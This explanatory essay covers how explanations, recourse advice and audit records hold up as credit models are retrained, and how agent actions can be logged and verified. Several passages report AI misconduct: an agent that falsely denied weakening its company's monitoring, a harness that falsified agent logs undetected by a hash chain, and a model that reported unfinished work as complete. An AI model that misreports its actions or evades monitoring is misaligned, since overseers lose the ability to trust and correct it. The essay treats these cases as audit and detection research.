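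How much explanations change depends on whether the model changes or only the data. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) ranked a fraud model's inputs by their average SHAP values in each of 21 months of synthetic card transactions. Wu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs of inputs swap places. The lowest value was 0.97 with a fixed model, meaning about 1.5% of pairs had swapped, and 0.71 with a model retrained every month, meaning about 15% had.

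Those figures cover all transactions. For fraudulent ones alone, even the fixed model's ranking fell to 0.82. On a second measure, the average movement from month to month was 0.057 for fraud and 0.012 for all transactions. Part of this difference is probably noise, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds and small samples vary more. Wu found that the figure for all transactions rose from 0.012 to 0.017 when the sample shrank from 2,000 transactions to 1,000. If that trend continued down to 400, the figure would be about 0.027, still less than half the fraud figure. Explanations for the cases investigators review can therefore shift while the overall chart looks steady. Wu tested one model and calls this part of the work exploratory.

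### A replacement test on fraud data

These comparisons don't show whether an explanation is right about the model, which Samuel Ozechi tested directly in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using real online card payments in time order. He trained a model on the first 60% and divided the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 transactions each. The mix of inputs shifted in every window, but he detected no change in how the inputs related to fraud.

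The model was an isolation forest, which detects unusual cases by repeatedly splitting the data at random. A transaction that ends up by itself after only a few splits counts as suspicious. The explanation method, ExIFFI, credits an input each time the forest splits on it, and gives more credit when the split narrows the group sharply. For a transaction in a group of 1,000, a split that moves it into a group of 10 gives the input a credit of 100, while a split that moves it into a group of 500 gives a credit of 2.

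To measure fidelity, Ozechi took the five inputs with the most credit, replaced their values with the medians from the training period, and ran the model again:

fidelity = |new score − old score| / old score

If the inputs named in an explanation matter, replacing them should change the score. Suppose someone told the woman that the lender had refused her because of her postcode. The formula does not use postcode, so replacing it would leave her risk at 31% and show that the explanation was false. In Ozechi's data, replacing the inputs that ExIFFI had chosen changed the score 12 to 24 times as much as replacing the same number of inputs at random.

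The fixed model's fidelity fell in each window, by 9.1% overall. Ozechi also trained a separate model on each of the four windows and tested all of them on every window:

| Data used for training | Fidelity in window 1 | Fidelity in window 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 0.0349 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
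| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that explanations become less accurate because a model ages. The model trained on window 4 was current for that window, but its explanations had lower fidelity there than on window 1, which came before its training data. The oldest model also had the highest fidelity of the five in window 4. Something about the later transactions seems to have lowered fidelity for every model in the table.

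One possibility is that the later scores depended on more inputs. The five leading inputs held 18% of the fixed model's total credit in window 1 and 17% in window 4. If a score depends on more inputs, replacing any five of them will change it less, even when the explanation has ranked them correctly. The measured fall could then mean that five inputs account for less of the score, rather than that the list is wrong. That would still be a problem for anyone who sends customers a short list of reasons.

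Ozechi's second experiment is closer to the lender's situation. He retrained the model on all the data up to each window and tested whether the original model's explanations still identified inputs that mattered to the new one. The old explanations kept 72% to 77% of the fidelity of fresh ones and were still about 14 to 16 times better than random choices. The gap appeared in the first window and did not widen, so most of the loss seems to come with the first retraining. Some of the gap may be chance, since isolation forests split at random and even two trained on the same data would differ.

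The fidelity of the retrained models' own explanations also rose in this experiment, from 0.036 in the first window to about 0.041 in the fourth, while it fell for every model in the table. The paper's conclusion that drift lowers fidelity therefore does not hold for a model that keeps learning from all the data so far.

Ozechi concludes that organisations should monitor fidelity separately, because detection measures do not reveal its loss. That could be true elsewhere, but in this study detection got much worse at the same time. The fixed model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Anyone watching that score would have noticed a problem long before a 9% change in fidelity mattered.

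The study covers one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method, and earlier research suggests that results vary by method. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods on six text-classification tasks, using data from a different period than the training data. Fidelity rose for some methods and fell for others. An organisation would need to test its own combination of model and method.

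### Advice that expires

People often use a counterfactual explanation as advice, so it has to stay true until they have acted on it. In January the lender also refused the man with a debt ratio of 0.1 and two missed payments, and correctly told him that a ratio of 0.07 would bring him under the 30% cut-off. He paid his debt down to that ratio and applied again in October, but the new formula put his risk at 33%, still above the cut-off. Even with no debts, his risk would have been 31%.

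Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. The woman might pay off enough debt to lower her ratio to 0.57, but a 5% pay cut would bring it back to 0.60. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, using a fixed model and data that included simulated trends, such as fluctuating incomes. On their loan data, one standard method's advice worked for 92% of people when it was given, but for only 13% fifty time steps later. Among methods that ignored trends, the best one's advice still worked for 39% of people after fifty steps. A method that forecast the trend reached 72%, but its results had a standard deviation of 41 points between runs.

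The size of the drop depends on the data. The method that fell to 13% on loans fell only from 99% to 88% on a second dataset, about income. The researchers had to simulate the trends because banks rarely release records of the same person applying twice, so nobody outside the banks knows how often real advice stops being valid.

Offering new advice each time someone reapplies does not fully solve this. De Toni and colleagues give the example of Alice, who needs several years to get a degree that would have qualified her for a loan. If the requirement has changed by the time she graduates, the lender can only give her another task that takes time, and the requirement may change again before she finishes it.

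### Advice built to last

Researchers have developed "robust" counterfactuals, which are meant to stay valid after a model is retrained. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one approach, which is to train many plausible versions of the model, with different samples of the data, random seeds or settings, and recommend a change only if a set share of them would accept the result. If the lender had done this and some versions had resembled the October formula, it would have seen that paying off debt might not be enough for the man. With one fewer missed payment, his risk would be about 14% under either formula. That advice is safer but much harder to follow, because he can't undo a missed payment and might have to wait years for it to drop off his record.

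How well such methods work depends on how the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, testing each piece of advice against the same eight kinds of change. Earlier studies each chose their own test, often the kind of change the method was built to handle.

One method, APΔS, looks for advice that stays valid under small random changes to a model's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its suggestions survived such changes, but only 11% survived when the researchers retrained the same network on the same data from a different random start. Small parameter changes are also the mildest of the eight kinds of model change, altering 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on a resampled dataset. A guarantee about small changes can be accurate and still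 give little protection to a lender that retrains its model from scratch.

Another method, RobX, moves each suggestion towards real cases in a region where the model's predictions are steady. For every dataset and every kind of change tested, at least 99.4% of its suggestions remained valid. But its suggestions tended to require larger changes to the original case. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, its stricter setting required changes about 43% larger than its milder one and was no more robust.

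The changed models in these results had all learned from the same pool of data. Suggestions that survive almost any retraining on similar data can still fail if the right answers themselves change enough. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) tested RobX under these harder conditions, with a model that kept updating to follow the changes. On one artificial data stream, only 29% of the original suggestions still worked at the end with one type of model, and 35% with another. On a second stream, 75% and 71% still worked, and on a third, almost all did.

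Their remedy is to repair the advice as the model changes, by adjusting each suggestion slightly whenever it fails or comes close to failing. At least 95% of the repaired suggestions were valid at the end of every stream. This is useful for software that stores suggestions it has not yet shown to anyone, but a person who has already received advice would see it keep changing. The man may have spent six months paying off debt when the lender tells him that missed payments now matter more. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then make some loans that its current model considers too risky.

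### Equally good models, different answers

Retraining can change decisions and the reasons for them even without drift, because training can be underspecified, as it was for the image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues. January's and October's formulas might be equally accurate on the same past loans but lead to opposite decisions about the woman. Researchers call such conflicts predictive multiplicity, and they call the group of models with nearly the best accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

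Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring the disagreement about each person with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = the number of models on the smaller side / the number of models

If the lender trained 100 equally good models and 40 of them approved the woman, her conflict ratio would be 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5, when the models split evenly. Each of these models gives the same answer every time, so the variation comes from training, whereas a single language model's answers can vary between runs.

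Frohnapfel and colleagues ran one experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Across more than two million decision trees of comparable accuracy, about 52% of people received conflicting predictions. With only 500 models the figure was 48%, so an organisation could get a fair estimate from far fewer models.

That 52% sounds worse than it is, because a person counts if even one tree among two million gives a different prediction. The definition of "comparable" can also be loose. In another of the paper's experiments, on employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers included any model within ten percentage points of it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of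 models, and that the problem may be "far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests".

The figures from Kostrzewa and Zięba are closer to what a lender would see, since they compare a model with its own retrained versions. Changing only the random starting point altered 4.6% of predictions on average, nearly as many as resampling the training data. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applicants could retrain on the same loans and change about 460 decisions, with no change in the applicants, the economy or its policy. The lender could still explain each new decision accurately from the new model, but it would struggle to say why those applicants deserved a different answer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier work, and proposes bringing the models' predictions closer together where they disagree,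 which reduces accuracy somewhat.

The difference between models may matter less if a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that research on multiplicity has generally examined only the models' outputs and has not tested whether the differences affect people's decisions.

Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history. If retraining replaced the income-based model with the gender-influenced one, decisions and accuracy would stay the same, so a lender that checks only outcomes would not notice that letters giving income as the reason had become false.

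Tuning can have a similar effect. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes they identify as important, and the range of settings that researchers try affects which genes they report. But attributions are only estimates, and according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), two models with different attributions do not necessarily work by different mechanisms.

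### Keeping the explanation with its model

The simplest way to avoid a false account of January's refusal is to produce the explanation in January and keep it with the model that made the decision. Ozechi similarly recommends treating explanations as "artifacts tied to the model that produced them" and generating new ones after every update. Those new explanations are for new decisions, so January's explanation remains the right one for January's refusal however often the lender retrains the model, although it may stop being useful as advice.

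*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that SHAP values can change sharply when drift moves a model's decision boundary, and notes that recomputing all past attributions at every step is usually infeasible. It proposes detecting where the explanations have changed, so that operators know which ones to recompute. This helps them see how the current model treats its current customers, but recomputing the explanation of a past decision with the new model would replace a true explanation with a false one.

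The lender would need to keep the woman's file, the formula, the two attributions, the background, and the explanation method and its settings. The formula matters even if the explanation was stored, because that explanation may have been wrong from the start. With the January model, an investigator can run a replacement test on the explanation or calculate a counterfactual that nobody requested at the time. Without the model, the investigator would have to rely on the lender's account. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that deployers also store a small number of alternative models, which would show whether good models disagreed on her case.

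A lender with both formulas can also explain why their results for her differ. *Delta-Audit* (2025) calculates each input's attribution under the old and new models and subtracts one from the other. The woman's log-odds fell by 0.3 between January and October. Her debt ratio accounts for a fall of 0.3 and her missed payment for a rise of 0.2, so the remaining fall of 0.2 comes from the change in the formula's constant. A report that listed only the inputs would leave out 0.2 of the 0.3 fall.

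Stępka and Stefanowski do something similar for groups, comparing the changes that typical members would need to get a different decision before and after drift. So far they have tested this on artificial data with known causes. If the lender applied the method to its two formulas, it could find that reducing debt had become a less effective way for refused applicants to get a loan, and it might then withdraw the advice it had given the man.

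## Records: reconstructing what a system did

In October the lender can explain January's refusal only from what it saved at the time. A complete record would let its staff recompute the woman's risk, find out who set the cut-off and compare her file with her neighbour's. But even a perfect record contains only what happened, not why a model produced one output rather than another.

### What a record can establish

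Some definitions of traceability, the ability to follow a decision back to what produced it, require a fuller record than others. Under the definition Ojewale and colleagues use, the lender would need the woman's file, the formula, the cut-off and the names of the people responsible. *Outlining Traceability* includes the system's purpose, so the lender would also need a record of why it chose to predict default instead of, say, profit.

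Some official definitions of traceability are just as demanding. Azarang quotes a technical report that defines it as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Under a design principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people should be able to trace a security-relevant action to whoever it was done for.

A complete record shows an investigator which inputs and version the system used, what steps it took and in what order, and which rule or person authorised the result. It does not show why the model chose as it did, so the lender could log a large neural network in full and still be unable to explain why it gave a risk of 31%. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit, writing that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

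*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) describes the same gap in research software, where a model may choose which simulation to run next. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why the model chose B over C. Alnasir says a record of such a choice needs at least the model version, the state of the inputs, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. In the woman's case, this record would explain why a risk of 31% led to a refusal, but not why her risk was 31%.

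### The lender's record, field by field

The table lists what the lender would have had to save in January.

| Field | What it contains | What it settles in October |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Her debts, income and missed payments, with sources and dates | What the lender knew about her |
| Calculated inputs | Debt ratio of 0.6, one missed payment, and the version of the code that worked them out | Whether the lender now calculates the ratio differently |
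| Model | The formula's three numbers, its version, the loans it came from and who approved it | Whether retraining explains the neighbour's loan |
| Output | Log-odds of −0.8, risk of 31% | Whether a fresh calculation matches |
| Rule | The 30% cut-off, who set it, when and why | Whether the policy has changed |
| Human involvement | Any loan officer who reviewed the case, or a note that nobody did | Whether a person overruled the software |
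| Explanation | Both attributions, the method and the background | What the lender could have told her at the time |
| Limits and appeal | That the refusal covers this application only, and how to contest it | What the refusal means and where she can complain |
| Time of writing | When the lender made the record | Whether its reasons date from before her complaint |

The neighbour's record needs the same fields. If the two records differ only in the model row, the retraining caused the different result, and the lender can confirm this by running both files through both formulas. If the lender had saved only the ratio and the result, it could not rule out a change in how it counts debts.

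Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9* calls for an unalterable audit trail of each person's inputs to the risk scores that US criminal courts use. Defendants, their lawyers and judges should have access to the trail, and an auditor should be able to recalculate the score from it. This is realistic for a fixed formula but harder for a hosted language model, which may not repeat its answer and which the provider may since have retired.

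Organisations often have much of this information but not in one place. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, which customers had access, and who approved any emergency fixes. The answers are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single chronological trail that also records human decisions, including approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. A bank could then require an approval entry before any deployment entry. It would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why this customer got bad advice.

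The last two rows of the table follow Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* (2026). Brandes asks whether a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain a decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes argues that the grounds must be recorded when the decision is made. An account written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

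Software can check the form of a record much more easily than its content. Brandes wrote three artificial records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. An automatic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and appeal route were all blank. Because Brandes designed both the format and the defects, these proportions don't predict how often real checks fail, but the blank record shows that passing a format check does not guarantee useful content.

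Real records can be nearly as empty. Brandes examined 25 statements from a European Union database in which online platforms give their reasons for restricting posts and accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the post or account fell under the rule the platform cited. A refusal notice that cited only "lending policy, section 4" would have the same defect. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, with no second human coder.

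### When an agent makes the decision

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with an agent. The agent reads the application, retrieves the lending policy, requests a record of the applicant's debts from a credit bureau, and hands the income check to a second agent that another company runs. Each step now needs its own log entry, with an identifier that links it to the step that caused it.

| Step | What to save | Where the chain can break |
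|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Who gave it, for whom, and what the agent had permission to do | Several people share one account, or the permission does not name the action |
| Model call | Model version, system prompt, settings, and the full text sent and returned | The log omits the version or a reply that the software rejected |
| Retrieval | Each document's identifier, version, status and text as the agent received it | Someone has since edited the policy, and the log has only its title |
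| Tool call | The exact request, the result, and an identifier that the bureau also logs | The two logs share no identifier, or the bureau keeps no copy |
| Handover | The message, the second agent's version and its answer | The other company keeps its own log and will not share it |
| Final action | An entry by the system that carried it out | An employee copies the answer into another file without its source |

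Even designers who care about traceability leave gaps. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes software that coordinates several agents and logs the run, task, preceding event, responsible owner, evidence and result of each check. The log doesn't yet identify the model, so an investigator could follow every handover without learning which model made the decision. The break in the last row comes from an ordinary office habit, pasting AI-generated material into work with no trace of where it came from. A participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described colleagues doing this and called it a significant issue.

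Current guidance on agents includes auditability as a separate principle, meaning that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a run and afterwards. Developers should build the logging and let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep their audit trails consistent.

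Under the same guidance, developers should log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how far retrieved information influenced its decisions. Software can record that a document entered the model's input, but it can't observe how far the document influenced a decision. Logging a model's stated reasoning also leaves open whether that reasoning is good evidence of its real reasons. An agent's account of its actions can be false too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring.

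### Checking a claim against several logs

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show why it matters who writes each record. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. More precisely, its policy requires a grant for each outgoing email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand for that recipient and file. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

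One email in March met the policy. All three records show the same recipient and file, and the approval came three seconds before the agent's entry. A second email went to a press address after somebody clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log has no approval for it. If that log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim, because a confirmation in a chat window shows only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account.

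The server's log for the hour when a third email was sent was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because a grant that is missing from the surviving records may still have existed. The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's own log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account.

One proven exception is enough to refute the claim that every email an agent sent in March was approved, but confirming the claim takes much more. If the agent sent two approved emails and logged both, its log would be the same as if it had also sent an unapproved email and left it out. An auditor who reads only that log cannot tell the two cases apart, and so cannot confirm the claim. The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, made at a point every email has to pass through. Even then,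 an approval does not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

### Tamper-evident logs

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as the answer to doubts about their records. These logs rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

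A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Say the lender logs the woman's risk (31), the cut-off (30) and the result (0 for a refusal), starting from a hash of zero:

- 7 × 0 + 31 = 31, so the first hash is 31.
- 7 × 31 + 30 = 247, so the second is 47.
- 7 × 47 + 0 = 329, so the third is 29.

If an employee later changes the 31 to 35 to make the refusal look less marginal, the three hashes become 35, 75 and 25. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the last hash no longer matches the stored 29. In this toy version, different entries can easily produce the same two digits. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

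The employee could also replace all three stored hashes, and the altered chain would then pass the check. The lender can guard against this by regularly depositing its latest hash with someone outside the company. That person would have 29 on record and notice that the lender's hash was now 25, without seeing the woman's file.

A hash chain can reveal changes made to log entries after they were written, but not whether the entries were true in the first place. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on an agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and usually writes the log too. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming tool, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

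The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log to which the software can only add entries, and the other thirteen lack even that. Logs can also have gaps when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, rejects any reply in which the model requests several tools at once, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the log was missing requests in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of 365 unaltered logs, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

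Careful reading often misses alterations to a log. The logs were useful for identifying the fault that the agent had been working on, which three AI models given the logs named correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. But when the researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, the model that best distinguished altered from untouched logs flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones.

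A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness contacts the model and acts on its surroundings, and checked the ledger and the harness's log against each other. In one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarms on 84 clean logs. The lender could similarly have its payment system and the credit bureau keep their own records of everything the agent requests. The second record must be independent in practice, because it adds little if the same team can edit both logs.

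### Provenance graphs

A log is a list in order of time, but a decision often depends on several things that happened months apart. A provenance graph instead connects each item to whatever it came from. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, uses three kinds of node: entities such as files and decisions, activities such as a scoring run, and agents, which here means the people, organisations or programs responsible. A simplified graph of the woman's refusal has three branches:

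past loans → January formula → scoring run → refusal

bureau report → debt ratio → scoring run

credit manager → 30% cut-off → refusal

The lender can follow the links backwards from the refusal to get the history of that decision. It can also follow them forwards when something turns out to be wrong. If the bureau admits that it sent incorrect debts for 200 people, the lender can find the decisions that used those reports and leave the other decisions alone.

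The error began at the bureau, so the graph has to extend beyond the lender to be much use. Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval call this wider tracing "decision provenance". According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, they argue that accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries, not just inspecting a model. Earlier research, according to the audit, described what should be traceable but did not map where the links break in a large working recommender.

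### The right action on the wrong authority

A link in a graph shows that a system used a document, but the document may have had no authority over the decision. Suppose the lender's manager once let staff approve applicants with risks of up to 35%, and that waiver expired in June. In October an agent approves an applicant with a risk of 25% and cites the waiver. The approval is correct because 25% is under the normal cut-off. A test that checks only outcomes would pass the agent, which might then use the same expired waiver to approve the next applicant at 33%.

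Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, uses an expired waiver to illustrate the problem and distinguishes three kinds of provenance:

- decision provenance identifies the current rules and accepted facts behind an action, as opposed to documents that the system merely retrieved;
- execution provenance links each task to independent evidence that somebody or something completed it;
- change provenance identifies earlier work that depends on a rule or fact that has since changed.

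Salas built a system called MATRIX to record all three and tested it with Phi-4, a small language model. In the first experiment, the model had to decide what to do in five invented office situations, using 13 documents that included drafts and expired waivers. Salas ran each situation three times. In an ordinary set-up, where the model retrieved documents and then acted, it chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that did not govern the case, none of which were expired waivers. For a harmless change of visual theme, it cited a brand standard and an exception for internal tools, and for an unresolved proposal about biometrics it cited a research note.

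One version of MATRIX checked whether each document applied before the model used it and made no such errors. A stricter version, which ran the check every time, relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs. The checks required 20% to 37% more calls to the model. The six errors came from two situations, each repeated three times, so they show that a system can take the right action based on the wrong document but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

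The second experiment involved six tasks for taking on a new supplier. The model reported all six as complete, although one, a data processing agreement, lacked the required evidence. The ordinary set-up accepted the report in all three runs, even after the model had reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open and, in a later version of the test, closed it when valid evidence arrived.

In the third, a privacy rule changed after the work was finished. Both set-ups produced correct, current results, but MATRIX used its record of dependencies to repeat only one task per run, three in all, while the ordinary set-up repeated all six, 18 in all. The saving depends on having the right links. Salas supplied them and told the system about the change. If a link were missing, MATRIX would leave an outdated task in place, whereas repeating everything would correct it.

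Salas also tested a rule that blocks a decision when a required type of authority is missing. On his own examples, it blocked all 12 incomplete cases and none of 120 runs with complete ones. He then tried a rule of this kind on 30 sets of documents that separate AI agents had prepared and reviewed. It blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but also all seven complete ones, so its 77% accuracy only reflects the share of sets that were incomplete. A system can therefore enforce a badly designed rule perfectly and keep an excellent record of doing so.

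The experiments are small, and Salas wrote the scenarios, the rules and the software, so the successes mostly confirm that MATRIX does what he designed it to do. The failed test is better evidence of how it might behave in an organisation whose documents he did not write.

### Privacy, cost and divided logs

The record that lets the woman contest her refusal also contains her income and debts. If the lender later has to delete them, a log that nobody can alter makes this difficult. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and short summaries, and keeping the full data in a separate, restricted store. The lender could then delete her file without breaking the chain. But the hash would only confirm that another copy was genuine, so if no copy survived, nobody could recompute her risk. Hashes can also reveal the data behind them. There are only 201 possible debt ratios between 0.00 and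 2.00, so anyone could hash them all and find hers, unless the lender combined her ratio with a long secret number before hashing it.

Storage is less of a problem for text. Another of Salas's tests used a history of 25,254 tokens, or roughly 100 kilobytes. A million histories of that length would take about 100 gigabytes, a small part of an ordinary hard drive. Images, copies of retrieved documents and old models take much more space.

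Reading the records takes far more work. One such history is about 19,000 words, or 80 minutes of reading, so a million would keep more than 600 people busy for a year. Summaries reduce the reading, but they can leave out important details. When Salas had a model compress that history, another model could recover the complete basis for a later correction in at most 7 of 40 attempts. It succeeded in all 40 with a targeted query of the original records. A lender is therefore better off searching its full log for the woman's case than relying on a summary.

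Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers, in which a company publishes a reference to a log entry, a hash and a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can then confirm that the entry exists without seeing trade secrets. Pointers do not help if the dispute depends on the hidden contents, or if the company deletes the entry.

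Nor would a complete set of logs settle who was to blame. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, point out that components can each pass a safety review and still cause harm in combination. They propose measuring each party's contribution as

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's part been removed)

If wrong data from the bureau raised the chance of a wrongful refusal from 10% to 60%, the bureau's contribution would be 0.5. A log records only what happened, so somebody has to estimate the 10%, for instance by running the case again without the error. The measure also fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the refusal. If the bureau sent wrong debts and the lender's agent used an outdated policy, correcting only one error would not prevent the refusal, so both companies would score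 zero. Hu and colleagues assign any remaining responsibility to institutions such as standards bodies, so in this case neither company would be held responsible.

Keeping records can also change what people write in them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had noticed a change at work called it positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of entries, put events into more favourable categories, or falsified records.

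## Tracing a decision inside the model

A full log contains a model's inputs and outputs, but not what happened in between. People could follow that part too in some older AI systems, because those systems applied written rules and could list the ones they had used.

### What a rule trace explained

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules that people had written with the help of specialists. A simplified rule might be that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, stains in a certain way and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their strengths, a and b:

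combined strength = a + b × (1 − a)

Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combined to give 0.8. A doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion, or WHY to see which rule had prompted a question. If 0.8 seemed too high, the doctor could find the rules responsible and dispute them.

Such a trace is completely faithful because it lists the steps the program actually took, but it does not give the reasons for the rules. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth, so a doctor who didn't know this could not judge when to make an exception. A trace also could not show that a rule was missing.

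### Why a neural network has no such list

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number, which is often zero if the total is too low. An ordinary network uses every weight to compute every output, so a list of the weights used in a refusal would be identical to the list for an approval.

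Individual neurons do not usually stand for single ideas either. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose the lender's network has only two neurons with which to keep track of three facts about an applicant. It could give each fact a pair of values:

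- heavy debts: (1, 0)
- a recent missed payment: (−0.5, 0.87)
- a new job: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three facts, so its value alone does not identify any of them. Later layers can still separate the facts by multiplying the two neurons' values by each fact's pair and adding the results. For an applicant with only heavy debts, this gives 1 for heavy debts and −0.5 for each of the other facts, so ignoring the negative numbers leaves only heavy debts, the right answer. But if all three facts are true, the pairs add up to zero and the information is lost. The arrangement works only when few facts are true at once, and researchers make the same assumption when they try to undo it.

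### Following the computation

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trace a language model's computation in five steps:

1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more units than the original, called features, but the training penalises it for using many at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.
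2. They run one prompt through the model and record the active features. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed, meaning its choice of which earlier tokens to draw on, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
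4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

Steps 1 to 4 produce an attribution graph. An attribution to inputs estimates how much the woman's debt ratio contributed to the decision to refuse her, while this graph is meant to also show the model's intermediate steps.

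The best-known test comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this answer had a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the swap could have failed to change the answer this way, the result is much better evidence for the path through Texas than a plausible story would be.

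A second example is closer to a rule. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last layers. The model therefore contains rule-like parts, but many of them influence the answer at once, and a list of them would not determine the result as MYCIN's rules did.

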